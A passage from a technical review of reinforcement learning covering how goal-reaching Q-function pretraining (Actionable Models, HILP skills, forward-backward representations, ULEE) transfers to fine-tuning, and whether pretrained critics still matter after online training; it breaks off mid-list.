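In *Actionable Models* (2021), Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues at Google trained one network to control a robot arm so that its workspace matched any given picture. They then continued training the network on rewards for grasping particular objects. The paper's algorithms are no longer current, but it is an early and unusually direct example of reusing a goal-reaching network for a new task.

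The state s is the current image from the robot's camera, and the goal g is a second image showing the desired outcome. The network takes both images and a proposed action a, such as moving the gripper or closing it, and returns Q(s,a,g). There is no separate policy network, so anything carried over from pretraining to the new task must be in the Q-function. To choose an action, a search procedure samples 64 candidates, keeps the top 10% by Q-value, and samples again around those.

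### The pretraining loss

The dataset contains no stated goals, so Chebotar and colleagues cut recorded episodes at random points and relabeled each piece with its final image as the goal. Training then minimises the sum of two squared errors:

[Q(s,a,g) − y]² + [Q(s,ã,g) − 0]²

The first error is for the recorded action a. Its target y is 1 if the next state is the goal. Otherwise, y is γ times the Q-value of the policy's next action, so value spreads backwards from a recorded success, as it did in the corridor of numbered cells.

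The second error pushes toward zero the value of ã, an action that the data do not show leading from s to g. Relabeling produces only successes, so without this term nothing would train the network to rate any action below the recorded one. Chebotar and colleagues justify the zero by assuming that a robot that departs from the recorded actions will not reach g, unless some trajectory in the dataset shows a recovery. The probability of reaching g after such a departure is then zero, and so is the Q-value.

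Actionable Models draws ã with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it more often pushes down the values of unseen actions that the network currently rates highly. This preference is mild because Q-values lie between 0 and 1, which makes the highest-rated action at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest. It also skips actions very close to the recorded one.

Without the second term, the real robots succeeded in 0% of trials. In simulation, relabeling alone failed on all four tasks, and adding random goals with a reward of zero solved only the easiest. Random goals often come from an unrelated scene, so ruling them out teaches the network little about which action to take. The real-robot data also contained no failed attempts at a goal image, because none of it came from a policy that pursued goal images.

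The assumption behind the term is pessimistic and biases the Q-function toward actions recorded in the data. If no robot in the dataset ever grasped a box from the left, the network learns a value near zero for that action, even if the grasp would work. This bias is a reachability prior in the sense used here, although it favours recorded ways of reaching a state rather than particular states.

### Joining episodes

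Some goals require more steps than any episode contains. For example, one episode might end with the robot holding a carrot, and another might start there and end with the carrot on a plate. The network needs to learn that the first episode was a good start toward getting the carrot onto the plate.

Chebotar and colleagues' solution, goal chaining, also pairs each piece of an episode with a goal drawn at random from the whole dataset. They don't know whether the robot could have gone on to reach that goal, so they use the network's own Q-value for the goal at the end of the piece as the final reward. If the network has learned from the second episode that the plate goal has a Q-value of 0.81 when the robot is holding the carrot, that number becomes the reward at the end of the first episode and spreads back to its earlier steps. If no route to the goal exists, the push to zero should eventually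 lower the estimate.

Actionable Models tests chaining in simulation by splitting recordings of a placing task into a grasping half and a placing half and shuffling them. Success dropped substantially without chaining. On the real robots, turning chaining off reduced success at placing an object in a container from 66% to 8%. The full method reached 92% on grasping the object shown in the goal image and 74% on rearranging objects, with 50 trials for each skill.

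With chaining, the network rates more states as reachable, so the prior covers more than what any robot did in a single episode. It is still limited to the dataset, because every goal is an image that some robot recorded.

### Two ways to reuse the network

The real-robot dataset contained over 800,000 episodes, or more than six months of continuous operation on seven arms. The episodes came from policies for 12 tasks with ordinary rewards, at every stage of training from random to near-optimal. Success rates ranged from 5% to 55% across tasks.

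For fine-tuning, Chebotar and colleagues kept the pretrained weights and the goal input, but set every pixel of the goal image to zero and trained the network on the new task's reward. They did this online in simulation for two tasks in which the robot had to find a specific object in clutter and lift it. The pretrained network learned both tasks significantly faster than a network trained from scratch. However, in the experiments of *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), naively pretraining a Q-function often brought no improvement.

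The real robots learned three grasping tasks from fewer than 10,000 episodes, little more than 1% of the amount of pretraining data. Pretraining raised the success rate from 0% to 27% for a box, from 4% to 20% for a banana, and from 1% to 20% for a milk carton. These rates are low, and far below the 92% that the pretrained network achieved when given a goal image. Unlike a goal image, however, a reward for lifting any banana doesn't have to match the current scene.

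The other form of reuse needs no pretraining. The network learns the new task from scratch, but the goal-reaching loss stays in the objective with a small weight ξ:

total loss = task loss + ξ · goal-reaching loss

In practice, ξ is the share of relabeled episodes in the training data. A second share of the same size contains relabeled episodes with an unseen action and a reward of zero, and the rest are ordinary task episodes with a blank goal. With ξ at 10%, this auxiliary loss also made learning significantly faster on both simulated tasks.

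### What could persist after fine-tuning

A blank goal does not specify a state to reach. Every goal in pretraining was a real camera image, so the network never learned values for a blank one, and its first estimates on the new task depend on how it generalises. They may resemble its estimates for a dark image, or an average over many goals. An average could favour well-connected states, as in the corridor example earlier, but nothing in the new objective would maintain that preference. The task reward defines a new target for every recorded step, and online experience would also reveal which inherited estimates were too high.

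The real robots had no such opportunity because they learned the three grasping tasks offline. The pretrained network's value estimates could therefore persist for any action missing from the new episodes. This may have helped, because the network had already learned to assign low values to unseen actions, which guards against overestimating them, a common failure of offline learning. The baseline started without that protection. Part of the gain could therefore come from these low values, and knowledge of how to reach states may contribute less than the results suggest.

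The fine-tuned network most likely keeps features from pretraining, meaning an internal description of what is in the image and how an action would change it. A network that can already distinguish a banana from a milk carton, and a closed, empty gripper from one holding an object, has less to learn about lifting bananas. In the terms used earlier, these features are a competence prior rather than a valuation prior.

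In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021) pretrained an image encoder to reuse in learning Atari games. They used three pretraining losses, one of which was goal-conditioned Q-learning. When they moved to training on a game's own score, they dropped the goal-reaching loss and cut the encoder's learning rate by a factor of 100 so that the pretrained features would change slowly.

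The auxiliary loss is different because training on goal-reaching never stops. It doesn't change the task's targets, which use the task reward and the Q-values for the blank goal. If the Q-function were a table with a separate entry for every goal, the two losses would affect different entries, and the auxiliary loss would have no effect on the task. Its benefits, and any bias it adds, must therefore come through the shared weights.

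A toy case gives a bound on this bias. Suppose the network were so small that it had to output the same number for both purposes, but the correct values were 0.5 for the task and 0.9 for goal-reaching. With ξ = 0.1, the best compromise is (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 1.1, or about 0.54. Unlike an error in the starting weights, this error would remain however long training continued. A network with enough capacity can use its goal input to produce separate values, so the error should shrink as networks grow. Chebotar and colleagues saw signs of competition between goals. Their goal-conditioned policies often performed worse on individual tasks than policies trained for one task alone.

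### Grasping was already in the data

The pretraining data very probably included episodes of robots attempting the same three grasping tasks, sometimes successfully. The data came from the project that *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) describes, whose 12 tasks include lifting a banana, a milk carton and a box. The simulated experiments have a similar overlap, because one of the four pretraining tasks was grasping food objects.

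The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the goal-reaching objective from that of 80 times more data. *MT-Opt* shows how much additional data can help under ordinary task rewards. A policy trained to lift a plastic sausage on 12,000 successful and 4,600 failed episodes succeeded 3% of the time. A network trained on all 12 tasks, with the same successes but many more failures taken from other tasks, reached 39%. Many of these added failures were successful grasps of the wrong object, which are useful for learning which object to pick. This gain is at least as large as those in *Actionable Models*, and it used no goal images.

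Kalashnikov and colleagues also found that training a shared network on more tasks improves it, even when the episodes stay the same. Training on 12 tasks instead of two raised success at lifting any object from 82% to 89%, and at placing one anywhere on a plate from 63% to 85%. This supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from shared features, but tasks other than goal-reaching may provide them too. To isolate the contribution of goal-reaching, Chebotar and colleagues would have needed to pretrain a second network on the same episodes with the original task rewards. Leaving the three objects out of pretraining would have been another useful control.

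"Actionable Models" includes only part of the baseline comparison, one of the four tests of a lasting bias. Its simulated curves compare pretraining with learning from scratch, but it uses them to draw a conclusion about speed and does not compare the states the robots visit. The real-robot baseline barely worked, so it can't be used for this test. The paper does not include the price test, the choice between equal options or the removal of the reward. The choice between equal options would be simple to arrange on this robot by placing one banana where the data contain many grasps and another where they contain few, provided the robot had learned to lift both equally reliably.

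### Adapting a policy to one goal at a time

Pretrained behaviour can change quickly when the new task is a single goal, as Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*. Their method, GC-TTT, starts from a policy pretrained offline to reach many goals. During an evaluation episode, it repeats the following steps:

1. Search the pretraining dataset for stretches of trajectory that start near the agent's current state.
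2. Score each stretch by the rewards along it plus the pretrained value of its last state for the current goal, and keep the best.
3. Train the policy on these stretches for 50 to 200 gradient steps, with the current goal as the only goal.
4. Act for 100 or 200 steps, then restore the pretrained weights and start again.

Bagatella and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of maze, each with two datasets, and on moving a cube with a robot arm. They used three pretraining methods: GC-BC, which imitates the data; GC-IQL, which learns a value function offline; and SAW, a newer method that trains the policy for distant goals to match the policy for nearby subgoals. The table gives success rates before and after adaptation. In the ant maze shown, the agent has to combine parts of several recorded trajectories.

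| Pretraining method | Average of all seven settings | Ant maze | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC-BC | 22% → 56% | 47% → 76% | 5% → 8% |
| GC-IQL | 39% → 61% | 24% → 68% | 74% → 75% |
| SAW | 87% → 91% | 98% → 97% | 73% → 71% |

The gains were statistically significant in 14 of 21 combinations, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. None of the three changes on the cube task was significant, and this was the only manipulation task to compare with *Actionable Models*. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each environment, but fixed settings gave nearly the same averages.

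More training on randomly chosen data did not help, because the policy had already converged on its original objective. Larger policies that used the same amount of compute at evaluation didn't help much either. Bagatella and colleagues conclude that current methods fit the average over goals but fail to fit each goal accurately. In one maze, the pretrained policy headed down and to the left from the start, away from its goal. After training on recorded routes around the obstacle, it headed right. This training slowed the agent to an average of a little over 10 actions per second, from about 190, and an episode of 1,000 steps took about 70 seconds.

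A few hundred gradient steps can thus override behaviour that took up to a million steps to learn. This is evidence against a competence prior that is resistant to change, at least in mazes. We can infer little from it about a valuation prior, because the reward is still for reaching a goal and the data are the same as before. Training is also too short for the weights to settle. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes test-time training as a temporary update and online fine-tuning as persistent optimisation, and only persistent training can reveal a lasting bias. *Dejavu* (2025) uses an equally temporary update on robots. Once before each episode, it updates a small correction to a frozen vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, and it resets the correction afterwards.

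GC-TTT also relies on the pretrained value function throughout, using its estimates to select the trajectories the policy learns from. Bagatella and colleagues tested how accurate these estimates need to be by adding random noise to them in the ant maze. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the average estimate did not reduce success, which was 78% compared with 73% without noise, but noise as large as the average estimate reduced it to 31%. A consistent bias toward familiar states, however, would not cancel out across many trajectories as random errors tend to.

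## Fine-tuning skills learned from temporal distances

Chebotar and colleagues fine-tuned their network with a blank goal, an input for which it had never learned any values. In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Park and Levine (2024) instead start from the pretrained behaviour that best fits the new task. They pretrain a policy offline, without task reward, to travel in whatever direction it receives as an extra input. They then choose a direction for the task and continue training online on the task's reward.

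The usual alternative, offline-to-online reinforcement learning, uses the task's reward in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so every new task needs its own pretraining. Surprisingly, Kim and colleagues found that pretraining without the task's reward often led to better results on that same task. They devote most of their analysis to trying to explain why.

### A map in which distance is travel time

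Kim and colleagues mainly pretrain with HILP, short for Hilbert foundation policy, which Park, Kreiman and Levine introduced earlier in 2024. HILP first trains an embedding ξ, a network that assigns every state a point in a space of, say, 50 dimensions. Training pushes the straight-line distance between two points toward the temporal distance between the states:

‖ξ(s) − ξ(g)‖ = d*(s,g)

Two spots on either side of a wall are far apart on this map if the agent has to walk around the wall, even though they are close together in the room.

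Any offline method for learning goal-conditioned values can supply the distances. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) trains such values with a reward of −1 for each step before arrival. The optimal value at d steps from the goal is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which levels off as d grows. Kim and colleagues use γ = 0.98 for most of their locomotion embeddings. At that discount, an embedding trained on these values would put a state 100 steps away at a distance of 43 and a state 200 steps away at 49. No state could be further than 50, so the embedding would compress remote regions.

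Even without discounting, the equality can't hold for every pair of states. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, but falling into a pit takes one step and climbing out may take many. The equality also fails for rings. In a ring of four cells A, B, C and D, A and C are two steps apart and B is one step from each, so B has to lie halfway between them. D has to lie at that same point, but B and D are two steps apart.

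### Why a closed loop earns nothing

After training ξ, HILP trains a policy π(a|s,z), where z is a direction of length 1 in the embedding space. The policy with a particular z is a skill, and its reward for a step from s to s′ is

(ξ(s′) − ξ(s)) · z

For an agent that can move one metre per step in any direction across an open floor, the floor plan is a perfect embedding. If z points east, a step east earns a reward of 1, a step west −1 and a step north 0.

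Without discounting, the rewards along a trajectory s0, s1, …, sN add up to

(ξ(s1) − ξ(s0)) · z + … + (ξ(sN) − ξ(s(N−1))) · z = (ξ(sN) − ξ(s0)) · z

The states in between cancel, so only the net displacement along z remains. A trajectory that ends where it started gets zero total reward for every z, however long it is. Because z has length 1, the total can't exceed the distance between ξ(s0) and ξ(sN), which is the temporal distance from the first state to the last if the embedding is exact. A skill therefore gets the most reward by ending in a state that is many steps away and lies in the direction of z.

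This is the same sum that potential-based shaping gives with Φ(s) = ξ(s) · z if γ is left out. The leftover term is a defect in shaping, but here the agent learns only from that term because pretraining has no other reward.

In practice, training uses discounting, so an agent can earn a little reward by looping, because the outward steps come before the return steps. Suppose the agent repeatedly walks two metres east and two metres back. At γ = 0.98 it earns about 1.01 in total, while an agent that walks two metres east and stops there earns 1.98. In general, the discounted return is a weighted average of the agent's later positions along z, minus its starting position. So circling earns no more than stopping at the point of the circle furthest along z, provided the agent can stand still there.

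HILP pretraining thus gives the agent a reachability prior that favors the far edges of the region covered in pretraining, whereas averaging values over goals pulled the agent toward the middle of a corridor. In a corridor, the HILP skills for the two opposite directions end at the two ends, and no skill ends at a middle cell.

### From a skill to a task

To choose z for a new task, Kim and colleagues take a small sample of recorded steps labelled with the task's reward r and find the z that minimises the average of

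[ r(s,a,s′) − (ξ(s′) − ξ(s)) · z ]²

This is ordinary linear regression. On the locomotion tasks, Kim and colleagues used 10,000 labelled steps, or 0.2% of the dataset. If the task is to reach a known goal, they convert the goal directly into a z. The labelled steps can also come from new data. In a separate test, they collected 10,000 steps online with random skills, fitted z to those, and still did better than pretraining on the task's own reward. A randomly chosen z performed worse than a fitted one.

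The skills can't express a task that rewards moving around a loop, because the predicted rewards around any loop sum to zero, while the task's rewards add up with every lap. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for every step clockwise around a square with sides of one metre. The four steps have displacements east, south, west and north. A z that predicts a positive reward for the step east predicts an equally negative one for the step west, so the regression's best fit is z = 0, which doesn't favour any direction.

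The limitation also applies to running if the observations leave out the robot's position on the track. The robot's legs return to the same posture with every stride, so each stride is a closed loop, like circling, and no z rewards running.

Fine-tuning can overcome this because it replaces the skill reward completely. Kim and colleagues hold z constant as an input to both the policy and the critic, load the pretrained weights of both networks, and train them on the task reward with the same algorithm as before. The new objective doesn't include displacement, so the pretrained networks are only a starting point, and their influence should fade with enough exploration. The agent still samples the old dataset alongside its new experience, so the states in that dataset continue to affect what it learns.

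### Results against pretraining on the task and training from scratch

The experiments cover nine simulated environments, including four robot bodies from the ExORL benchmark, mazes for a four-legged robot, a kitchen where a robot arm must complete four subtasks, and a robot hand that twirls a pen or opens a door. Most fine-tuning runs lasted a million steps. Across 14 tasks with eight runs each, unsupervised pretraining generally did better than two baselines that used the same learning algorithm. One baseline pretrained on the task's reward, and the other started from scratch with the old data in its replay buffer.

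The table gives scores for six of the tasks, with an arrow between the scores before and after online training. In the mazes, a score of 100 means success in every episode. "Skills" is Kim and colleagues' method. IQL is the algorithm they used for fine-tuning on these tasks, RLPD trains from scratch on a mixture of old and new data, and Cal-QL is a specialised offline-to-online method. "Diverse", "play", "partial" and "mixed" are names of datasets.

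| Task | Skills | IQL, pretrained on the task | Cal-QL, pretrained on the task | IQL from scratch | RLPD from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra maze, diverse | 22 → 54 | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Ultra maze, play | 17 → 58 | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Large maze, diverse | 11 → 95 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 71 | 94 |
| Large maze, play | 14 → 88 | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 56 | 81 |
| Kitchen, partial | 48 → 75 | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | 74 | – |
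| Kitchen, mixed | 48 → 74 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 61 | – |

In the large maze with diverse data, the best methods all finish at 94 or 95, whether they pretrain on skills, on the task or not at all, so the skills have no visible effect on the final score. In the ultra mazes, which are twice as large, skill pretraining reaches 54 and 58, while neither from-scratch method gets above 5. Because these baselines are so weak, the gap is little evidence of a lasting bias. Exploration is a more likely explanation, since an agent that already knows how to cross a maze finds the reward much sooner.

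IQL pretrained on the task's own reward starts with an advantage but finishes below IQL trained from scratch on four of the six tasks. In the large maze with diverse data, for example, it scores 59 against 71. Differences in set-up could account for some of this, since most of the baseline scores come from earlier papers. But the results suggest that a pretrained network can hurt an agent's performance for the length of a normal training run, even if the network doesn't favor particular states.

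The scores on the left of the arrows in the "Skills" column also show what happens when the chosen skill stays frozen. It scores between 11 and 22 in the mazes and 48 in the kitchens. Kim and colleagues compared fine-tuning with three ways of reusing the pretrained skills without changing them:

- executing the single best skill;
- training a higher-level policy that chains skills together;
- adding a new policy and choosing at each step between it and the old ones.

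Fine-tuning did significantly better than all three. They attribute this to gaps and poor behaviour in the dataset, which leave the frozen skills imperfect. The limit on what a fixed set of skills can express, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem on skill learning, would also give fine-tuning an advantage.

### What transfers is mostly in the critic

Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to practising many skills, which they say gives the critic better features. The critic's last layer computes Q(s,a) as a weighted sum of features, w · ζ(s,a), where ζ is the output of the layer before. If two consecutive steps have nearly identical features, the critic has to give them nearly identical values, so it struggles to represent the differences from which the agent learns what to do. Researchers call this feature collapse and measure it by the dot product ζ(s,a) · ζ(s′,a′) between consecutive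 steps, high values of which tend to accompany poor performance.

On all four tasks analysed, the dot product was lower after pretraining on skills than after pretraining on the task. A network that predicts returns for every direction has to distinguish neighbouring steps, because a step that is good for one direction is bad for the opposite one. A single task reward makes this distinction less necessary, especially if the reward is zero almost everywhere. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but two other results support it. Transferring only the critic helped more than transferring only the policy, and the advantage of pretraining on skills over pretraining on the task nearly disappeared when the dataset contained only expert trajectories, which offer little variety.

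In an experiment that bears more directly on reachability, Kim and colleagues initialised the critic with the embedding ξ, which contains the map of temporal distances, plus one added layer. After fine-tuning in the large maze with diverse data, this agent scored 5.5, compared with 94.5 for the agent that started with the critic trained on skills. A representation learned by contrasting states that are near and far in time scored 37.5. Encoding how far apart states are was evidently not enough. Kim and colleagues suspect that a network's features are useful for further Q-learning only if the network has already been trained with Q-learning, even on a different reward.

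The particular skill reward seems less important. Kim and colleagues also pretrained with ordinary goal-conditioned IQL and with a method that derives its features from data on which states follow each other. Both worked better than pretraining with the task's reward. If critics trained in such different ways are all good starting points, the reason is probably not a shared bias toward distant states.

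None of these experiments recorded where the fine-tuned agents spent their time. HILP's skills head for the edge of the map and earn no reward for circling, which leads to the unusually clear prediction that agents fine-tuned from them should favor distant places. An experimenter could test this by offering equal rewards for walking laps near the start and for standing in a far corner, correcting for travel time, and checking whether fine-tuned agents choose the corner more often than agents trained from scratch.

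### When the new rewards are on a different scale

A pretrained critic predicts sums of skill rewards, and the task's rewards may be much larger or smaller. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 0.8 per step at γ = 0.98 has a discounted return of about 40. If the critic's estimates averaged 5 during pretraining, nearly all of them are far too low for the new task. The large updates that follow can destroy the critic's useful ranking of actions.

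Kim and colleagues prevent this by reward scale matching. During pretraining, they track the mean and standard deviation of the skill rewards and use them to normalise those rewards. They then normalise the task rewards to the same mean and scale. They say that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. If it can, subtracting a constant from every step's reward changes how much the agent gains by finishing early. They don't use the technique in the mazes, the kitchens or the hand tasks, where rewards are sparse.

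In two tasks with dense rewards, making a walker run and making a cheetah run, performance without the technique dropped at the start of fine-tuning and ended substantially lower than with it. A mismatch at transfer can therefore affect the whole training run, and an experimenter comparing final scores could mistake the damage for a bias in the agent's preferences.

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) may have run into the same problem in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. Their method, ELLM, describes the agent's situation to a language model, asks it for sensible goals, and rewards the agent when a description of what it has just done is close enough to a suggested goal. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, agents trained this way learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than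 three, and agents with access to the game's true list of achievements unlocked nine.

Fine-tuning these agents on a single Crafter task worked poorly for every pretraining method in the comparison. Du and colleagues suspect that the relevant features and Q-values change too much between pretraining and fine-tuning, especially when the density of rewards changes. Many different actions are rewarded during pretraining, while a task such as making a sword rewards only that. They did not try rescaling the rewards to test this hypothesis.

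They solved this by leaving the old weights out of the new agent. They trained a new network on the task, and whenever it was due to take a random exploratory action, they let the pretrained policy choose the action half of the time. If the agent explores on 10% of its steps, the pretrained policy controls 5%. The pretrained policy is only an exploration prior, because it influences the new agent only through the experience it produces. The new agent has no inherited values to unlearn, although it could still settle for a reward that the old policy helped it find early.

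With this approach, ELLM was the only pretraining method that made some progress on all seven Crafter tasks. The results varied widely between tasks and runs, depending on whether the agent had learned the relevant skill during pretraining. The language model also never suggested some skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and Du and colleagues warn that such omissions can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. The main comparison was with two novelty-seeking methods, so it is better evidence of which pretraining method is best than of how a fully trained agent would differ from one without pretraining.

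Direct fine-tuning did work in their other environment, Housekeep, where a robot has to put misplaced household objects where they belong. Pretraining there rewarded picking up objects and placing them sensibly, which is nearly the final task, so the result fits the hypothesis about changing rewards. Agents that received the suggested goals as an input still got worse when fine-tuning began, probably because all the suggestions formed a single text, so changing any one of them changed the whole input.

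### Representing rewards that pay for loops

Forward-backward representations avoid HILP's restriction to displacement. They start from the successor measure M, which gives the discounted share of its future that an agent will spend at each pair of state and action, starting from s and a. Two networks, F and B, learn to approximate this share relative to how common the pair is in the data:

F(s,a) · B(s_f,a_f) ≈ M(s_f,a_f | s,a) / ρ(s_f,a_f)

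A ratio of 3 means that the agent will visit that state-action pair three times as often as it appears in the dataset. The Q-value is the sum of each future pair's share times its reward. Since M is approximately ρ times F · B, this sum is approximately F(s,a) · z, where z is the average of B times the reward over the data. Choosing z again requires only a set of labelled steps, but B now receives the action as well as the state. It can therefore represent clockwise and anticlockwise steps differently, so z no longer averages out to zero for a task that rewards laps.

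In the original version, the policy and F depend on each other. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that this circularity rules out the standard convergence proof, and that the networks still had visible errors after 100,000 updates in an environment with three states. They also prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the estimated Q-values are always arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

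Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, estimates the successor measure of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. The policy for a new task then picks the action that would have the highest value if the data-collecting policy took over afterwards. This method converged to errors below one in a million within 40,000 updates in the three-state world, but its values depend on how the data-collecting policy behaved. Suppose going left leads to a certain reward of 0.3, while going right leads to a hall with a door worth 1, which the data-collecting policy entered only one time in ten. Ignoring discounting, going right then has an estimated value of 0.1, so the new policy goes left, even though it would have used the door every time. This bias toward past behavior should disappear in fine-tuning as the critic learns the agent's own returns.

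Zheng and colleagues tested fine-tuning on two tasks: making a four-legged robot jump, and manipulating a drawer and a window. They initialised TD3, a standard algorithm, with the policy for the fitted z and trained it online for a million steps without the old data. They report 40% higher sample efficiency on average than with other kinds of pretraining, although a figure caption gives the original forward-backward method as the comparison. Sample efficiency was 2.25 times that of TD3 trained from scratch.

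By the end, the fine-tuned agents had reached the level at which TD3 from scratch levels off. TD3 learns these tasks, and the runs are long enough for the scores to meet, so the benefit of pretraining was speed. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the agents could still differ in which states they visit, but it is closer to a proper test of lasting bias than any in the ultra mazes. Performance also did not drop when fine-tuning began. Zheng and colleagues think this is partly because they discarded the pretraining data.

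They also ran HILP as a baseline, but with a reward of ξ(s) · z for each state instead of the displacement between states. This version rewards the agent for where it is, so the rewards don't cancel out around a loop. It could reward an agent for staying on a circular track, but not for going round it in one direction. Its results therefore don't show how Kim and colleagues' skills would have performed.

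### Self-imposed goals and very long fine-tuning

The longest fine-tuning runs come from Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*. His method, ULEE, trains a policy that doesn't receive its goal as an input. The policy has to discover what earns a reward over several episodes in the same environment, using its memory of earlier attempts. Pretraining repeats a cycle:

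1. A separate search policy explores an environment and collects candidate goals from the states it visits. It earns more for finding harder ones.
2. A network predicts how often the main policy would fail at each candidate after having had time to adapt.
3. ULEE picks a goal with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main policy practises on it, and the outcome helps to train the predictor.

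All of these goals are states that some policy has reached, as in hindsight relabeling. But the limits on difficulty exclude goals that the main policy already reaches nearly every time, so practice doesn't concentrate on the most familiar states.

Pappalardo fine-tuned the policy on 2,048 unseen tasks in small grid worlds with objects and hidden rules, for up to a billion steps. It stayed ahead of training from scratch the whole time. DIAYN, an older method that trains skills that are easy to tell apart, gave a slight early advantage on some benchmarks, but this soon vanished. Without ULEE, at least 40% of the tasks on the two harder benchmarks remained unsolved, and no method solved 80%. Even after a billion steps, the gap probably reflects exploration more than a lasting preference, as in the ultra mazes.

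Comparing two versions of ULEE is more informative, because both had extensive pretraining and differed only in what counted as a goal. In one version, the agent had to reproduce the number of objects of each kind, which teaches it to use and transform objects. In the other, it had to reproduce its own position and the exact layout of the grid, which is closer to ordinary goal-reaching. After 20 episodes of adaptation on a door-unlocking task, the version trained on object counts had an average return of 0.75 and the other 0.02. On a task of crossing a large empty room, the object-count version scored 0.23 and the other 0.53, though results varied widely between runs.

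Pappalardo then trained both versions further on a large set of tasks with ordinary rewards, and measured their returns on unseen tasks. On the benchmark where he compared them, the version trained on object counts had higher average returns over four runs early on, but the difference was negligible after 5 billion steps. Both were still ahead of an agent trained from scratch, so the benefit of pretraining lasted longer than the effect of the particular goals the agents had practised.

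## Whether a pretrained Q-function still matters after online training

Kim and colleagues found that transferring only the critic helped more than transferring only the policy. Perry Dong, Ron Polonsky, Dorsa Sadigh and Chelsea Finn (July 2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared two agents with the same pretrained policy, one with a pretrained critic and one without. The pretrained critic gave little or no advantage.

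This critic was trained on the task's own reward rather than on goal-reaching, so the result applies to a reachability prior only by analogy. A critic trained on the task's reward should start closer to its final values than one trained to reach goals. If even that head start disappears, any head start from pretrained goal values probably would too. The analogy is weaker for features, because a critic trained on many goals has to distinguish actions in ways that a critic trained on one task does not.

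### How EXPO uses the critic

The study's learning algorithm, EXPO, is designed for diffusion policies. These produce an action by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over several steps, ten in this case. Training such a policy directly to maximise Q is unstable, because the learning signal has to travel back through every step. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, avoid this by dividing the work:

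1. A base policy learns only by imitating actions in the replay buffer.
2. A small edit policy learns to add a correction that raises the action's Q-value. Each component of the correction must lie between −β and β.
3. The agent samples eight actions from the base policy, adds a correction to each, and takes whichever of the 16 candidates has the highest Q-value.

The critic's update assumes that the agent will choose its next action in the same way.

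With this arrangement, an untrained critic can't hurt performance much, because even its arbitrary first choices are among actions that come from a competent policy or are close to ones that do. On 12 simulated tasks, Dong and colleagues saw no large drop in performance when fine-tuning began, even though both the critic and the edit policy started from random weights.

### Two critics, one policy

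The July 2026 study used six robot-arm tasks. Three came from the Robomimic benchmark and give a reward only on completion: lifting a block, moving a can to a bin, and fitting a nut over a square peg. The other three came from OGBench and give partial credit for subtasks: arranging two cubes, manipulating several objects in a scene, and solving a puzzle with buttons that change colour. The pretraining data contained 10 to 100 demonstrations per task.

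The researchers trained the base policy by imitation. They compared a Q-function pretrained on the demonstrations with one started from random weights, running each condition three times. Pretraining the Q-function gave little or no improvement, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage later disappeared and both agents reached similar success rates. The main experiments used one Q-function update per environment step, but the result was the same with 20 updates per step, for both EXPO and RLPD.

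This result would be expected from Wiewiora's equivalence if the Q-values were stored in a table, since the effect of starting values fades with enough experience. The study's settings also suggest a simpler reason. Both agents had the demonstrations in their replay buffers, and half of every batch of 256 transitions came from them. If the ten demonstrations last about 100 steps each, they contain about 1,000 transitions, and the critic without pretraining processes that many demonstration transitions every eight updates. It soon learns whatever the pretrained critic learned from the same data. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of processing the demonstrations early, which is smaller than the benefit of having them at all.

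With three runs per condition, small differences would be hard to detect. The study also reports success rates but not which states the agents visited, so it covers only part of the baseline comparison, and only for the critic. Both agents started with the same policy, so any bias in that policy would affect them equally.

### What the pretrained critic had learned

To find out why pretraining didn't help, the researchers measured preference accuracy. In each of a set of states, they compared an action from the base policy with one from an agent that reinforcement learning had trained to succeed in nearly every attempt. Preference accuracy is the share of states in which a critic assigns the higher value to the trained agent's action. Random guessing would score 50%. Because any single trained agent has quirks, they trained ten reference critics and averaged over them.

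They applied the measure in a deliberately favourable case, with a base policy that already succeeded almost every time and a critic trained on that policy until its values settled. This critic's preferences were close to those of the reference critics but did not match them. They conclude that the critic learns the wrong values in pretraining, because it estimates returns under the old policy, while fine-tuning requires returns under the final policy.

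Suppose a robot can approach a peg from the side or from above, and its pretrained policy is imprecise in the last few centimetres. It succeeds in 50% of attempts from the side and 40% from above, so an accurate critic assigns the side approach a higher value. Online training then corrects the imprecision, and the success rates rise to 90% from the side and 99% from above. The critic's ranking, which was correct for the pretrained policy, is now wrong. A goal-conditioned value that measured how reliably the pretrained agent could reach a state would go out of date in the same way.

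This explanation seems incomplete, because the two sets of preferences were close, and a nearly correct critic should provide some head start. The demonstrations in both replay buffers would explain why it didn't. The measure is also coarse, because it counts trivial and disastrous disagreements equally. And when two actions are equally good, a critic that ranks the base policy's action higher isn't wrong.

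### Better data helped where better weights did not

If the critic's target is the problem, an obvious repair is to improve the policy during pretraining, so that the critic estimates the returns of something better. The researchers tried three versions of this, all offline:

- training EXPO's edit policy on the demonstrations;
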